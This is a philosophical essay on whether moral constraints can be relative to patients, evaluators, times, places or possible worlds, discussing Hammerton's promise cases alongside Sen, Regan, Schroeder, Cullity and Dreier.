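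The second theory Hammerton discusses is T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Suppose a principle allows Alfred to break one promise to Marvin in order to keep five others to him. Marvin has no reason to reject it, since he benefits. Alfred has none either, since he does less wrong, and no third party has a complaint. But if the principle allows Alfred to break his promise to Marvin for the sake of five other people, Marvin loses and can object that this is unfair, so it could be reasonable for him to reject it.

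This argument is convincing when Marvin is the only promisee but less so when there are six. If Alfred wrote Marvin's report, he would break a promise to each of the five colleagues, so they would have a complaint too. All six complaints are of the same kind and equally serious, so Marvin's ability to object does not show that his objection should prevail. A contractualist would have to explain why it matters that Marvin's promise falls due first, which is what the two sides already disagreed about.

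Contractualists also disagree about how much weight such complaints should have. Otsuka (2018), in *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off*, agrees with Scanlon, against Parfit, that it matters morally whether a person is worse off than she could have been. But he denies that all that matters is whether we can justify a principle to each individual. He thinks the "anonymous goodness" of a distribution matters too, which is roughly how good it is regardless of who gets which share. Someone with a view like this could accept that Marvin has a fair complaint and still think it better for Alfred to let down one person than five.

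### Trade-offs within a life and between lives

Third, Hammerton draws support from the idea that weighing benefits against burdens within one person's life differs from weighing them across several people's lives. It can be rational to accept a painful operation for better health later. Many people infer that others may sometimes impose such burdens on us for our own good, but deny that they may do so merely because somebody else would gain more than we lose. Hammerton states this as the principle that it is permissible to harm a person to maximize her own total welfare, but not to maximize the total welfare of other people. Some who accept the principle add that harming one person for others' sake becomes permissible if enough is at stake.

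The principle is patient-relative by Hammerton's definition, since it treats harm differently depending on whether the person harmed also benefits. The utilitarian rule to maximize total welfare is patient-neutral. Hammerton argues that the principle also gives the right verdicts about Alfred, because it lets him break tonight's promise to Marvin for the sake of five other promises to Marvin, but not for the sake of promises to five other people. But the principle only permits Alfred to break the promise for Marvin's sake, whereas the same-patient rule requires him to.

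Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, finds the underlying idea in a 1758 book by Richard Price. Price objected that a theory concerned only with total happiness makes no distinction between one being whose pleasures exceed its pains and a population in which many are miserable so that more can be happy. Later philosophers used the term "separateness of persons" for what such a theory leaves out. Robert Nozick argued that when we sacrifice one person for others, no larger social being gains by it, and the person we sacrifice has no other life in which to be compensated. Thomas Nagel argued that treating the interests of several people as though they belonged to one person distorts the claims those people have against each other.

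As Steuwer points out, utilitarians can answer this objection without believing that humanity is one enormous person. They can accept that people are separate and still ask why we should not weigh gains against losses across lives as we do within one. Critics such as Parfit and Joseph Raz also argue that the objection proves too much, because if it is always wrong for one person to lose so that others can gain, morality could never require even a small sacrifice for others. Steuwer tries to find a middle position, on which the separateness of persons limits such trade-offs without ruling them all out.

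A pair of cases that Steuwer adapts from Nagel shows the difficulty. In the first, you have one child with a painful disability, and she can be treated only if you move to the city, away from her friends and the countryside she enjoys. It seems you may move if the treatment would help her more than the move would harm her. In the second, you have two children, and the move would benefit the disabled child but burden her healthy sibling. Steuwer thinks you may plausibly move even if the burdens to the healthy child are somewhat greater than the benefits to the disabled one.

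These cases support Hammerton's general claim, because it matters whether the benefits and burdens fall on one child or two. But they don't fit his principle, which would forbid you to burden the healthy child for her sibling's sake even if the benefits were greater. Trade-offs between lives seem to be special because fairness matters between people, and fairness sometimes favours making one person worse off to help another who is in greater need. So we can accept that these trade-offs are special without accepting that Alfred must write Marvin's report.

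The part of the principle about a single life also needs qualifying. As Hammerton states it, this part would permit a surgeon to operate on a competent adult who has refused if the operation would make her life go better, but most people think she has the right to refuse. Steuwer's example doesn't raise this problem because parents often have to decide for a child. But Marvin is an adult, and he may want to decide for himself which promises Alfred keeps.

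### Patient-relative rules that are not about welfare

Hammerton thinks patient-relativity is broader than the distinction between these two kinds of trade-off, and he gives two examples. The first is a rule that the guilty ought to be punished. Suppose a court can punish an offender now only if several others, guilty of comparable crimes, escape punishment later. Or suppose it can punish an offender for one crime now only if the same offender escapes punishment for several later crimes. People who want as much deserved punishment as possible will leave the first crime unpunished in both cases. Others may refuse to let one offender go unpunished in order to punish more people, but accept leaving one crime unpunished in order to punish the same person for several. Their rule is patient-relative, but on many retributive theories it has nothing to do with how well the offenders' lives go.

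This shows that a patient-relative rule need not be about welfare, although the rule still involves adding up punishments. Hammerton's other example involves no adding up. John Taurek argued that if we can save either one stranger or five, we should not automatically save the five. Some philosophers who agree say that we should give everyone the greatest equal chance of rescue, which here means tossing a coin. If Alfred applied this rule to his promises, he would toss a coin between Marvin and the other five, giving each promisee a one in two chance. If all six promises were to Marvin, there would be nobody else to be fair to, and Hammerton expects that Alfred would follow a further rule to break as few promises to Marvin as possible.

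The equal-chance rule is a good example of patient-relativity because it depends on who the promisees are without adding up benefits or broken promises. In *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules*, Hammerton rejects both this rule and a weighted lottery, which would give Marvin a one in six chance and the others five in six, because most people think that numbers count when everything else is equal. The main reason to believe in constraints is that they match common sense, so he thinks it would be odd to interpret them in a way that conflicts with common sense.

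### Breaking a promise for the promisee's own good

Someone who thinks that Alfred must always keep the promise due now can refuse to make an exception for Marvin. Hammerton suggests she might argue that breaking a promise may disrespect the institution of promising, which could be wrong even if it harms no one and treats no one unfairly. Alfred would then have to write tonight's report even though Marvin would do better if he didn't. Hammerton doesn't answer this objection, because he is trying to show only that a moral theory could contain patient-relative rules, not that any of them are true.

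The objection is not very persuasive in this form. If Marvin releases Alfred from tonight's promise, Alfred does nothing wrong by leaving the report unwritten, and nobody thinks he has insulted the institution of promising. That institution seems to exist largely to give Marvin a say in what Alfred does. This suggests a better objection. If Alfred breaks the promise because he has worked out that Marvin will benefit, he is making a decision that belongs to Marvin. He ought to phone Marvin and ask. If Marvin agrees, Alfred no longer has to break a promise. If Marvin still wants the report tonight, it is doubtful that Alfred may ignore him for Marvin's own good.

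The same-patient rule is therefore most plausible when Alfred can't reach Marvin and has to guess what he would want. Since the six promises are equally important, Marvin would presumably want Alfred to keep five of them. But Alfred could make a similar guess when the promises were made to different people. Suppose he knows that Marvin cares much more about his five colleagues' work than about his own report, and would gladly release Alfred if he heard about the problem. Many people would probably then say that Alfred may do the work for the five, even though the promisees are different. If so, whether Alfred may break the one promise depends on whether Marvin would agree, and it matters that Marvin is the only promisee mainly because people usually agree to what benefits them.

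## Whether dependence on the patient is relativity at all

Suppose Alfred may break tonight's promise to Marvin for the sake of five other promises to Marvin, but not for the sake of promises to five other people. That leaves open whether his duty is *relative* to Marvin in the way that the ban on killing is relative to the agent. In *Relativized Rankings*, Hammerton restates the analogy that led him to say yes in 2016. Some people think that an agent may kill one person to prevent two killings if she would otherwise commit those killings herself, but not if somebody else would. For them, what is permissible depends on whether two killers are the same person. If it can also depend on whether two promisees are the same person, duties seem to be relative to patients as well as agents.

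Hammerton now thinks this was a mistake. An agent-relative rule is relative because it gives different ultimate aims to agents in different positions. Whether two agents are the same person may matter under the rule, but that doesn't make it relative. A position is a standpoint, such as being Alfred, or being Alfred on Monday. There is no corresponding patient position. When Alfred decides whether to write the report, he decides as Alfred, tonight. His aims involve Marvin and the other colleagues, but he doesn't get a second set of aims by deciding "as" one of them.

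Hammerton also makes the point about rankings. The fact that all six promises are to Marvin is neutral, so people can take it into account from any position. If it makes one outcome better than another, it does so in Alfred's, Sita's and Marvin's rankings alike. He calls such facts "accessible" from every position, which isn't quite the right word, since Sita can also see that Alfred is the one who would break the promise. But that fact may be a reason for Alfred to rank the outcome lower without being a reason for Sita to do so.

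### Identity without relativity, and the reverse

Hammerton says he had confused relativity with *identity-dependence*, in which an act's permissibility depends on whether two patients, agents or times are one and the same. Relativity and identity-dependence can each occur without the other.

A rule can be identity-dependent without being relative to agents or times. One example is the rule that each agent must do what she can to ensure that nobody has to undergo a painful operation for somebody else's benefit. This rule allows a surgeon to operate on Ruth if Ruth will be healthier for it, but not if only her brother will, so it matters whether the person who suffers is also the person who gains. But the rule is agent-neutral and time-neutral, because it gives Alfred and Sita the same aim, and gives them that aim on both Monday and Thursday.

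In the reverse case, people's rankings differ because of a relationship. Hammerton compares an outcome in which someone's mother drowns with one in which an equally worthy stranger drowns. If the mother is Sita's, Sita ought to rank her mother's drowning as worse, while Alfred, who has no ties to either woman, ought to rank the outcomes as equally bad. Neither Sita nor Alfred acts in these outcomes, so the difference can't depend on whether Sita is one of the agents in them.

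Identity arguably still matters here, because it matters whether the woman who drowns is Sita's mother. Hammerton has a better example involving time. Many people would rather have had a very painful experience yesterday than be about to have a moderately painful one. If both experiences were in the past, or both in the future, they would prefer the moderate one. Their ranking changes with the time from which they make it, but it depends on whether the pain comes before or after that time, not on whether two times are the same.

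Identity-dependence is easily mistaken for another kind of relativity because it affects where relativity appears. In the promise cases, whether the constraint is time-relative seems to depend on whether the promisees are the same person.

### What the formal test detects

Hammerton's formal test from 2016, which looks for an identity sign in the brackets, has trouble even as a test for identity-dependence. Besides the same-patient rule, it misses this one, which covers same-patient and different-patient cases together:

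(x)(t)(x should at t act such that [(y)(if x breaks a promise to y at t, then x does so in order to keep more promises to y)])

In words, the rule is that nobody may break a promise to a person now except to keep more promises to that same person. This is too strict as stated, because it would stop Alfred from breaking a promise in order to save a life. But it forbids him to neglect Marvin for the sake of five other colleagues and allows him to neglect Marvin for Marvin's own sake. Its verdicts depend on whether the promisees are the same, although its formula contains no identity sign. So Hammerton's later restriction, that the sign must connect patients and not agents, doesn't help here.

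The sign is missing because of how the notation works. We can say that two promises are to the same person by using the letter y twice. The different-patient rule needed a sign because y and z can stand for the same person, so we have to add "y ≠ z" to say that they don't. If we adopted a convention that different letters always stand for different people, the different-patient rule would lose its sign too, although it would still tell Alfred to write Marvin's report. Whether a rule is relative to something shouldn't depend on how we choose to write it.

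This test also differs more deeply from the tests for agents and times. In those tests, we put different people or days into a slot at the front of the rule. We can't do this with "Marvin" and "Ruth", because no letter at the front stands for a patient. In the different-patient rule, y and z appear only inside the brackets, where they already cover everybody. We should have tested for a patient slot instead of a certain symbol in the brackets.

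### What a slot for the patient would have to do

Two conditions seem necessary for a theory to have such a slot, or *index*. The correct ranking of outcomes must differ from one patient to another, and each ranking must fix someone's aims.

Hammerton's 2016 case seems to meet the first condition. In it, Marvin does better if Alfred breaks his promise, and Ruth does better if he keeps it. Which outcome is better depends on whether we count only promises to Marvin or only promises to Ruth.

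Hammerton's 2020 chapter distinguishes a weak sense in which a ranking can be relative from a strong one. Michael Smith, for example, has explored the view that to judge one outcome better than another is to judge that you would prefer it if your preferences were fully informed, coherent and unified. On this view every ranking is relative to some person. But if everyone's idealized preferences agreed, there would still be only one correct ranking, and value would be relative only in the weak sense. A patient index would be of little interest unless it made value relative in the strong sense, and the rankings for Marvin and Ruth do differ.

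The second condition is harder to meet. Alfred has one decision to make, and nothing so far makes either Marvin's or Ruth's ranking his own. If he adopts only one, he ignores the other person. If he combines them, he has a single ranking that takes both people into account, and everyone else could share it.

### "Good for Ann" and "good relative to Ann"

"Good for Ann" and "good relative to Ann" mean different things. The first means that Ann's life goes better, while the second means that an outcome ranks higher from Ann's position, whoever gains by it. Rankings for patients are therefore different from the familiar fact that an outcome can be good for one person and bad for another. Hammerton cites Donald Regan, Broome and Mark Schroeder on the need to distinguish the two phrases.

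In his first example, several people are drowning, and either a woman called Azra or five others will be rescued. Azra and everyone else can agree that her rescue would be better *for* her and that saving the five would be morally better. Now suppose a murderer will kill Azra and another innocent person unless Azra kills a third. Killing would be better for her, because she would live. But if there is a constraint on killing, and we express it as a ranking, killing is worse *relative to* her.

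The two notions also apply to different things. Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'*, points out that rain is good for trees, and trees are not agents. "Good for" needs only something that can do well or badly, so it is the natural notion for patients. "Good relative to" is supposed to guide what someone does, so it has to have a place for an agent, as Schroeder (2006) puts it in *Not So Promising After All*.

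"Good for" is easy to understand, but several philosophers doubt that "good relative to" makes sense. In a passage Hammerton quotes, Broome understands the claim that breaking my promise is against my interests, but he doubts that the general good can look different from my position as an agent.

Schroeder develops the doubt with three would-be murderers, Franz, Hans and Jens. A consequentialist can forbid each of them to murder, even to prevent the other two murders, by ranking outcomes relative to the agent. But if "good-relative-to" is a technical term for whatever relation gives the right answers, Schroeder says, we might as well call it "orange-relative-to". The theory that everyone should produce the most of what is orange relative to them would explain the constraint equally well, and nobody finds that theory attractive. He thinks it doesn't help to say that Franz's murder is worse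 "from Franz's point of view". If this means that Franz's point of view represents his murder as worse than the other two, then that point of view is wrong, since the three men's situations are symmetrical. The constraint would then depend on everyone's point of view being mistaken in the same way.

In *Neutral and Relative Value*, Cullity (2015) replies by starting instead from the idea that good things are those it is *fitting* to favour. Suppose his daughter and a stranger's son apply for different, equally good jobs, and both succeed. Cullity can see that both results are good, but it is fitting for him to celebrate his daughter's news and not the son's. For the son's parent it is the other way round. Fittingness can therefore be a relation between an object, a response and a responder, and when it is, an outcome can be good relative to one responder and not to another.

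This is different from "good for", because Cullity needn't gain anything from his daughter's job. It also doesn't depend on what he thinks. Her success would still be worth his celebrating if he were depressed and felt nothing about it, and part of what is wrong with depression is that he would fail to respond to her success.

Schroeder anticipated a reply like this. If fittingness always involves a responder, he argued, then an outcome can be neutrally good only by being good relative to everyone. But defenders of constraints want to say that when Franz refuses to murder, the outcome is neutrally worse but better relative to Franz. That would make it worse relative to everyone, including Franz, so it couldn't also be better relative to him. Jussi Suikkanen avoids this problem by defining neutral goodness in terms of what an impartial spectator would fittingly favour. Cullity imagines a race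 between two equally deserving runners, where it may be fitting for each runner to prefer to win and for an impartial spectator to prefer a tie. He adopts Suikkanen's definition but adds that the spectator's impartiality must itself be of a fitting kind, since a judge who decides a lawsuit by tossing a coin is impartial too.

This seems enough to show that "good relative to" is intelligible, but it does less to answer Schroeder's complaint about oranges. Many people feel that it can't be wrong to do what is best. They may be thinking of what an impartial spectator would favour, and if so, that feeling doesn't support constraints.

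The reply also doesn't support a slot for the patient, because the slot it provides is for the responder. The two parents are observers, and the daughter, whose life is going well, is part of what they are responding to.

### Acting for someone's sake

Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen's *Analysing Personal Value* (2007) comes closer to giving the patient a separate role. It proposes that an object has personal value for someone if and only if there is reason to favour it *for her sake*. For example, Ann's friends might have reason to preserve a photograph of her grandmother for Ann's sake, even if it is worthless to the world at large.

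He deliberately makes Ann part of the attitude, not part of the reason. The photograph is special in how people should care about it, so everyone can recognize its value, not just Ann. His account therefore includes the patient without relativity. A discussion of his later book on the subject in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews confirms that he distinguishes his account from one that reduces personal value to agent-relative value. Fletcher's *The Locative Analysis of Good For Formulated and Defended* likewise separates what is good for a person from what she believes to be good and from what has agent-relative value for her.

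Some philosophers also speak of "patient-centered" ethics. The Daily Nous guest post *Where Should Moral Philosophy Begin?* uses the term for a way of thinking in which we mostly set aside our own position as the person deciding and make the people affected just as salient. This is closer to the opposite of relativity, since the purpose is to look at the act from a more neutral standpoint.

The phrase "a reason *for* Ben to act *for* Ann's sake" shows why a place for the patient is not enough. Ben has the reason, and he would be helping Ann. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2008), in *Normative Reasons and the Agent-Neutral/Relative Dichotomy*, argues that reasons differ from values in that something might be good without being good for anybody, but a reason to act is always a reason for someone who is able to act.

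Rønnow-Rasmussen considers a possible exception, suggested by Wlodek Rabinowicz. If a boat is overcrowded, somebody ought to leave it, though nobody in particular ought to. He answers that this looks like a reason for there *to be* someone who leaves, not a reason for action. If he is right, a ranking for Ann can't guide action until we know who is to act on it.

### Patients who judge, and people who act for them

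A patient such as Ann might also use the ranking herself. For example, Marvin may correctly rank his own disappointment as worse than Ruth's, and Ruth may correctly do the opposite. In a footnote, Hammerton accepts that this could be a real kind of relativity, but he classifies it as relativity to the evaluator, the person judging the outcomes, who in this case is also a patient.

This seems right, because a person can have either role without the other. If Marvin's mother is drowning a thousand miles away, he may correctly rank her death as worse than a stranger's, although he isn't the patient. A newborn can be a patient before she can rank anything.

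But a baby can have someone who acts for her, so a slot for the patient begins to look useful. Suppose Ann and Ben are young orphans, each with a guardian who has a duty to promote the child's welfare, and a school has one free place. As far as their duties go, each guardian should prefer that their own child gets it. If someone replaces Ann's guardian, the new guardian has the same aim as the old one. If the two guardians swap children, their aims swap too. We can call such an aim *beneficiary-relative*, since it depends on who the beneficiary is and everyone who serves that beneficiary shares it.

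This meets both conditions, since the rankings for Ann and Ben differ and each fixes somebody's aims. It does not replace relativity to the agent, because the rule "each guardian must promote her ward's welfare" still gives different guardians different ultimate aims. Relativity to the beneficiary also explains which guardians will agree.

It is less clear that we ever need the extra slot. The best case for it would be a single guardian of both children. If reasons are relative only to agents and times, she should have one ranking at any given time. If we add a slot for the beneficiary, she has two, one as Ann's guardian and one as Ben's, and she needs a further rule to decide who gets the school place. That description is natural if she has to sign a separate application on behalf of each child. But we could also say that she has a single aim, that both children do well, and that it is hard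 to achieve.

Alfred is in neither situation. Nobody has appointed him to look after Marvin's interests against Ruth's, and his duties to both of them are his own. So Hammerton was right to stop applying the label to the promise cases, even if it fits something else.

The withdrawal doesn't change his verdicts about those cases, and the same-patient rule is still relative to the agent but not to the time. But the table of eight combinations becomes a table of four, for agents and times, and whether the identity of the patients matters becomes a separate question.

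Using the old name to mean identity-dependence would be misleading here. When two people's aims are relative, one person can succeed while the other fails, as when Ann gets the school place and Ben doesn't, whereas Alfred and Sita succeed or fail together under the rule about painful operations. Someone could still use the name that way, and Cullity notes that philosophers already draw the distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons in two ways. He advises recognizing both without confusing them.

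## One account for every index: agents, evaluators, times, places and worlds

To test whether a ranking is relative to agents or times, we keep the possible outcomes fixed, change who is judging them or when, and see whether the correct ranking changes. In *Relativized Rankings*, Hammerton extends this test to other features of a person's position. He calls a ranking *position-relative* if it can be correct from one position and incorrect from another.

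Suppose a moral theory assigns a ranking of outcomes to every position i. We can write

X >ᵢ Y

to mean that outcome X is better than outcome Y relative to i. A position has several parts, such as who is judging and what day it is, and each part fills a slot, or index. The theory is relative to an index if changing what fills that slot, and nothing else, changes the correct ranking in at least one case.

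For example, suppose that Alfred and Sita have each made several promises, and that there are two possible outcomes:

- X: Alfred breaks one promise on Monday, and Sita breaks four on Thursday.
- Y: Sita breaks two promises on Monday, and Alfred breaks two on Thursday.

These outcomes can be judged from four positions. For each position, the table gives the better outcome according to four simple theories. On every theory, the outcome with fewer broken promises is better, but the theories differ in which promises count.

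| Position | Everyone's, on any day | The evaluator's own, on any day | Everyone's, today only | The evaluator's own, today only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfred, Monday | Y | X | X | Y |
| Alfred, Thursday | Y | X | Y | X |
| Sita, Monday | Y | Y | X | X |
| Sita, Thursday | Y | Y | Y | Y |

If every broken promise counts, Y is better from all four positions, because it contains four broken promises and X contains five. If people count only their own broken promises, the ranking reverses when we replace Alfred with Sita, but not when we change the day. If only today's broken promises count, the ranking reverses when we change the day, but not when we change the person.

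Suppose people count only the promises they themselves break on the current day. Changing either the person or the day reverses the ranking, and changing both restores it, so we have to change one index at a time. Alfred on Monday and Sita on Thursday both rank Y higher, even though this theory is relative to both agents and times. If they count everyone's broken promises on the current day instead, they disagree, even though that theory is agent-neutral.

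### Evaluators who are not agents

Alfred and Sita are judging outcomes in which they act. But people's rankings can also differ when they can do nothing, as with the drowning mother. Suppose a flood has trapped Sita's young daughter on one roof and a stranger's son on another, and a rescue boat can reach only one of them. Sita, who is in another city, should hope it reaches her daughter, and the boy's father should hope it reaches his son.

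For the same reason, Cullity denies that the two parents' judgements in his job example are agent-relative. The slot in the schema is therefore for the evaluator. Someone deciding what to do also evaluates the outcomes open to her, so agent-relativity is the special case in which the evaluator has a choice to make.

Although rankings of outcomes can vary in this way, verdicts about acts don't. Suppose the boy's father is piloting the boat and saves his son. Sita can correctly rank this outcome as the worse of the two. But on what Hammerton describes as the standard understanding, she must also accept that the father acted rightly, because whether his act is right depends on the ranking relative to him.

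### Sen's doer, viewer and self-evaluation relativity

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen was the first to propose a consequentialism with relative rankings, in an article of 1982. He distinguished three kinds of relativity, defining them by what people may do and what they may permit others to do. Boltuc (2013), in *Non-Homogenous Moral Space*, sets out the definitions. Write A(i, i) for "i may do this act" and A(i, j) for "i may permit j to do this act". There are then three kinds of neutrality:

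- Doer neutrality: A(i, i) if and only if A(i, j). A person may do the act just in case she may permit someone else to do it.
- Viewer neutrality: A(i, i) if and only if A(j, i). A person may do the act just in case someone else may permit her to do it.
- Self-evaluation neutrality: A(i, i) if and only if A(j, j). One person may do the act just in case another person may do it.

Each kind of relativity is the failure of the corresponding neutrality for some pair of people. Any two of the neutralities entail the third, so if one kind of relativity is present, at least one other must be too. Suppose doer neutrality and viewer neutrality both hold, and Alfred may do the act. Doer neutrality implies that he may permit Sita to do it, and viewer neutrality then implies that Sita may do it. The reverse follows in the same way, so self-evaluation neutrality holds. The other two combinations work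 similarly.

Three acts illustrate the possible pairs. Suppose Alfred is a surgeon and Sita is not, and each of them has a child.

| Act | Alfred may do it | Alfred may let Sita do it | Sita may let Alfred do it | Sita may do it | Relative to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| torture one person to save two others from torture | no | yes | yes | no | doer, viewer |
| remove a patient's appendix | yes | no | yes | no | doer, self-evaluation |
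| help Alfred's child instead of Sita's | yes | yes | no | no | viewer, self-evaluation |

The entries about torture follow what Cullity describes as the usual view among people who accept a constraint against it: I must not torture one person to save two, but you should not intervene to stop me. The entries about the children assume a strict theory, on which parents must do whatever they can to get help for their own child. Many people would reject this theory and say that Sita may let Alfred help his own child.

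A(j, i) concerns what j may permit, so "Alfred must not torture, and Sita need not stop him" combines a verdict about Alfred's conduct with one about Sita's. Viewer relativity therefore doesn't mean that there are two correct answers to whether Alfred may do something.

Sen was mainly interested in viewer relativity as applied to outcomes, or *evaluator relativity*. In his Lindley Lecture, *Objectivity and Position* (1992), he sees no reason why a murderer and someone else with the same moral values must regard the murder as equally bad. Othello, who has strangled his wife Desdemona, is not free to view her death as other people might, because he is responsible for it. Sen thinks a consequentialist who requires everyone to rank the outcome the same way begs the question of how each person should view it.

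Sen thinks this dependence on position is compatible with objectivity. If someone remarks that the moon looks small from where she is standing, anyone else could stand there and confirm it. Her remark would be subjective if it depended on her own peculiarities, so that others in the same position could not see what she saw.

He recognizes that the distinction depends on what we include in a position. A terrified man may mistake another man's rolled umbrella for a gun. If his terror is part of his position, the umbrella really does look like a gun from there. Similarly, if a person's moral opinions are part of the position from which she ranks outcomes, every ranking will be correct from some position. The schema is useful only if positions consist of facts such as who someone is, whose parent she is, and what time it is.

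### Regan's objections

In 1982 Sen compared the goodness of outcomes to the beauty of Mount Everest, which might be beautiful from five miles to the south but not from five miles to the east. Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, accepts this about Everest but denies that it helps with morality. The mountain looks different from the two places because different patterns of light reach them. Suppose Jones's son Tommy breaks his leg. Jones thinks this is terrible, while Smith thinks it is a shame but not as bad as Jones thinks. Regan finds no "moral light" that would explain how both could be right.

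The closest he can come is the thought that Jones ought to care more about the leg than Smith does, which he considers a different idea. Cullity's account of relative value in terms of fitting responses implies that it is the same idea. If that account succeeds, the comparison with Everest is unnecessary.

In the more important objection, Regan grants that outcomes can be good from a point of view. Consequentialists want the goodness of outcomes to explain why acts are right. If "good from Jones's point of view" means only "what Jones must bring about", it can't explain why Jones must bring it about. So the phrase has to mean something independent, as "beautiful from the south" does. But then Jones can correctly judge how good an outcome is from any point of view. He can say that the broken leg is terrible from the position of Tommy's father and less bad from the position of someone who isn't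 his father. Regan asks why Jones should act on one of these judgements instead of the other.

Thomas (1997), in *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, quotes Sen's reply that, of the various roles a person could consider, "one of these roles is his own". This identifies which ranking belongs to Jones. But Regan accepted that Jones is Tommy's father and doubted only that this fact is enough to explain why Jones should act on the father's ranking.

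Someone who believes in constraints and special duties could also accept, as a basic principle, that people have a special responsibility for what they do and for those close to them. This seems reasonable, but the principle would then explain part of why people have these duties. That is a problem for a consequentialist who hoped to derive every duty from the value of outcomes, but it matters much less to someone who uses relative rankings only to describe what people should do. Regan also admits that this objection is weaker than his arguments against other interpretations of Sen, and that on a neutral theory goodness explains rightness only "more completely".

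Thomas avoids the problem by making reasons relative and leaving values neutral. His case comes from Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*, in which Captain Vere condemns an innocent sailor to death. The philosopher Peter Winch said that he could not have done this himself, but that in a sense Vere acted rightly. Thomas thinks two people in a case like this can agree about all the values at stake and still have different reasons, because one is the doer and the other a viewer. The doer's reasons would apply to anyone in his position, whatever their personality.

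If goodness is the same for everyone, Regan's question about whose goodness to promote doesn't arise. But Thomas deliberately allows only two locations, doer and viewer. These aren't enough for the flood case, because Sita and the boy's father are both viewers but should hope for different outcomes.

Regan also argues that evaluator-relative theories have bad results in practice. Suppose Jones can help either his own child or Smith's, and he asks Smith for advice. If everyone should do what is best relative to himself, Smith should tell Jones to help Smith's child, even though Smith knows that Jones ought to help his own child. A neutral theory can also require insincere advice, for instance to someone who always does the opposite of what he is told. But in that case the adviser is trying to get him to act rightly, whereas Smith is trying to get Jones to act wrongly.

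In another of Regan's cases, each of two men can either benefit his own child or give a larger benefit to the other's child, and neither can influence the other's choice. If both favour their own, both children do worse than if both men had given the larger benefit.

Hammerton answers the point about advice by changing the ranking. Ordinary morality forbids manipulating other people into acting wrongly, so we can say that, relative to Smith, tricking Jones into helping Smith's child is worse than Jones not helping that child. Similarly, where everyone loses by favouring their own, we can place outcomes in which people cooperate higher on everybody's ranking. Hammerton concedes that this seems a little ad hoc. Regan had anticipated a version of the answer about advice, in which a separate requirement of sincerity restricts what people may do for the sake of good consequences. Because one person's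 acts can influence another's in countless ways, he doubted how much of the consequence-based theory would be left after all the restrictions it would need.

These replies leave some conflict between people, since Sita and the boy's father still want different things from the pilot. According to Boltuc, Sen answered that if the correct moral view contains such conflicts, it is a mistake to insist on a view without them. That answer is fair if we are trying to find out what morality requires. Regan's complaint has more force against someone designing rules for people to live by, because a designer can choose rules that create less conflict.

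### Weak and strong relativity

We can attach an index to any theory, even one on which everybody should rank outcomes in the same way. In the promise example, even if every broken promise counts, someone could say that Y is better *relative to Alfred*, better *relative to Sita*, and so on. This is relativity in Hammerton's weak sense, and it becomes strong only if the rankings also differ. Sen similarly said, in a remark that Thomas quotes, that a state of affairs might happen to be good from every position and its goodness would still be positional.

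Strong relativity is the kind that matters for constraints, because if Alfred and Sita have separate but identical rankings, Alfred should kill for the Mafia, just as he should on a neutral theory.

Hammerton draws on the work of Michael Smith to explain the difference. Suppose a falling tree narrowly misses a child. Everyone has a reason to be glad that *a child* escaped injury, but the child's mother has the additional reason that *her child* did. We can't describe her additional reason without referring back to her. If features like this help to determine rankings, people's rankings will sometimes differ. If rankings depend only on features such as a child's having escaped injury, they will all agree, even if we write somebody's name beside each one.

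### Relativity to places

An index is easy to add, so a list of further candidates isn't evidence that morality is relative to them. We have to find a case in which varying the candidate reverses a plausible ranking. Hammerton discusses two candidates that the philosopher Jamie Dreier has proposed, place and possible world.

Some philosophers, including Frances Kamm, think we have stronger duties to help people who are physically near us. Dreier suggests this view would support relativity to places, though he rejects the view himself. Hammerton argues that it wouldn't, even if distance does matter. Everyone could agree that it is good for people to give priority to those near them, just as everyone could agree that it is good for parents to look after their own children. For rankings to be relative to places, someone at the harbour would have to think it better for people at the harbour to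 help those near the harbour than for people at the station to help those near the station, and then think the opposite when she reached the station. Nothing in Kamm's view implies this, and it is hard to see why anyone would believe it.

A defender of distance might make the stronger claim that Alfred must help the person near him even if he could instead get two other people to help those near them. But this would make the duty relative to Alfred, whose aim would be that *Alfred* helps whoever is near *Alfred*. He has that aim at both the harbour and the station, though what he must do to achieve it differs. If he must help whoever is near him now, the duty is also relative to times. Once we know who is acting and when, the facts about the world determine where he is, so making the duty relative to places as well adds nothing here.

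Some duties that seem to belong to places come from a person's job. A lifeguard has to watch one beach and not the next because her employer assigned her to it, and she doesn't acquire a new duty by walking along the shore. If her employer moves her to another beach, she will have different people to watch, but her aim will still be to protect the swimmers on the beach in her charge.

### Relativity to possible worlds

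A possible world is a complete way things could be, including everything that ever happens. Dreier's case for making rankings relative to worlds involves a choice about whether to bring many new people into existence. They would have very good lives, but they would use some of our resources and make our own lives slightly worse. To give it some numbers:

- World A: we each have a welfare of 10, and the new people never exist.
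- World B: we each have a welfare of 9, and the many new people each have 8.

Suppose the welfare of people who never exist has no moral significance. If we create the new people, their good lives count and outweigh our small loss, so B is better than A. If we don't create them, only the one unit we would each lose counts, so A is better than B. Hammerton reports that Dreier interprets this as each world being better relative to itself.

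This passes the test for an index in the strong sense. If we keep the evaluator and the time the same and change only which world is actual, the order of A and B reverses. But the result can't help us decide what to do, because our choice determines which world is actual. We would have to know what we will do before we could know which ranking applies. Other indices don't have this problem. Alfred normally knows that he is Alfred and that it is Monday, and nothing he chooses will change either fact.

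Dreier agrees that the index plays no role in deliberation, but he thinks it can explain how we should feel afterwards. Whichever world we bring about, we can be glad that we did. He also uses the index to interpret what Larry Temkin calls essentially comparative value, without giving up the principle that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

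The explanation of our feelings is less attractive if we change the numbers. Suppose the new people would be miserable, but creating them would raise our own welfare from 10 to 11. If we create them, their misery counts, so we have chosen the worse outcome. If we don't, their misery doesn't count, and we have given up a benefit for nothing, so we have again chosen the worse outcome. We would have to regret either choice, but people who decline to create miserable lives for a small benefit to themselves have nothing to regret. Perhaps one could avoid this by counting the misery of merely possible people and not their happiness, but that would need its own defence. Without one, relativity to worlds seems to be a tidy way to describe one view about future people, and any problems with that view are problems for it too.

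### One ranking of centred propositions

So far we have described relativity by giving different people different rankings. Schwarz, in *Centred propositions and agent-relative value*, finds this unattractive because a prohibition on killing requires the same thing of everyone. He would rather give everyone the same ranking and change what it ranks.

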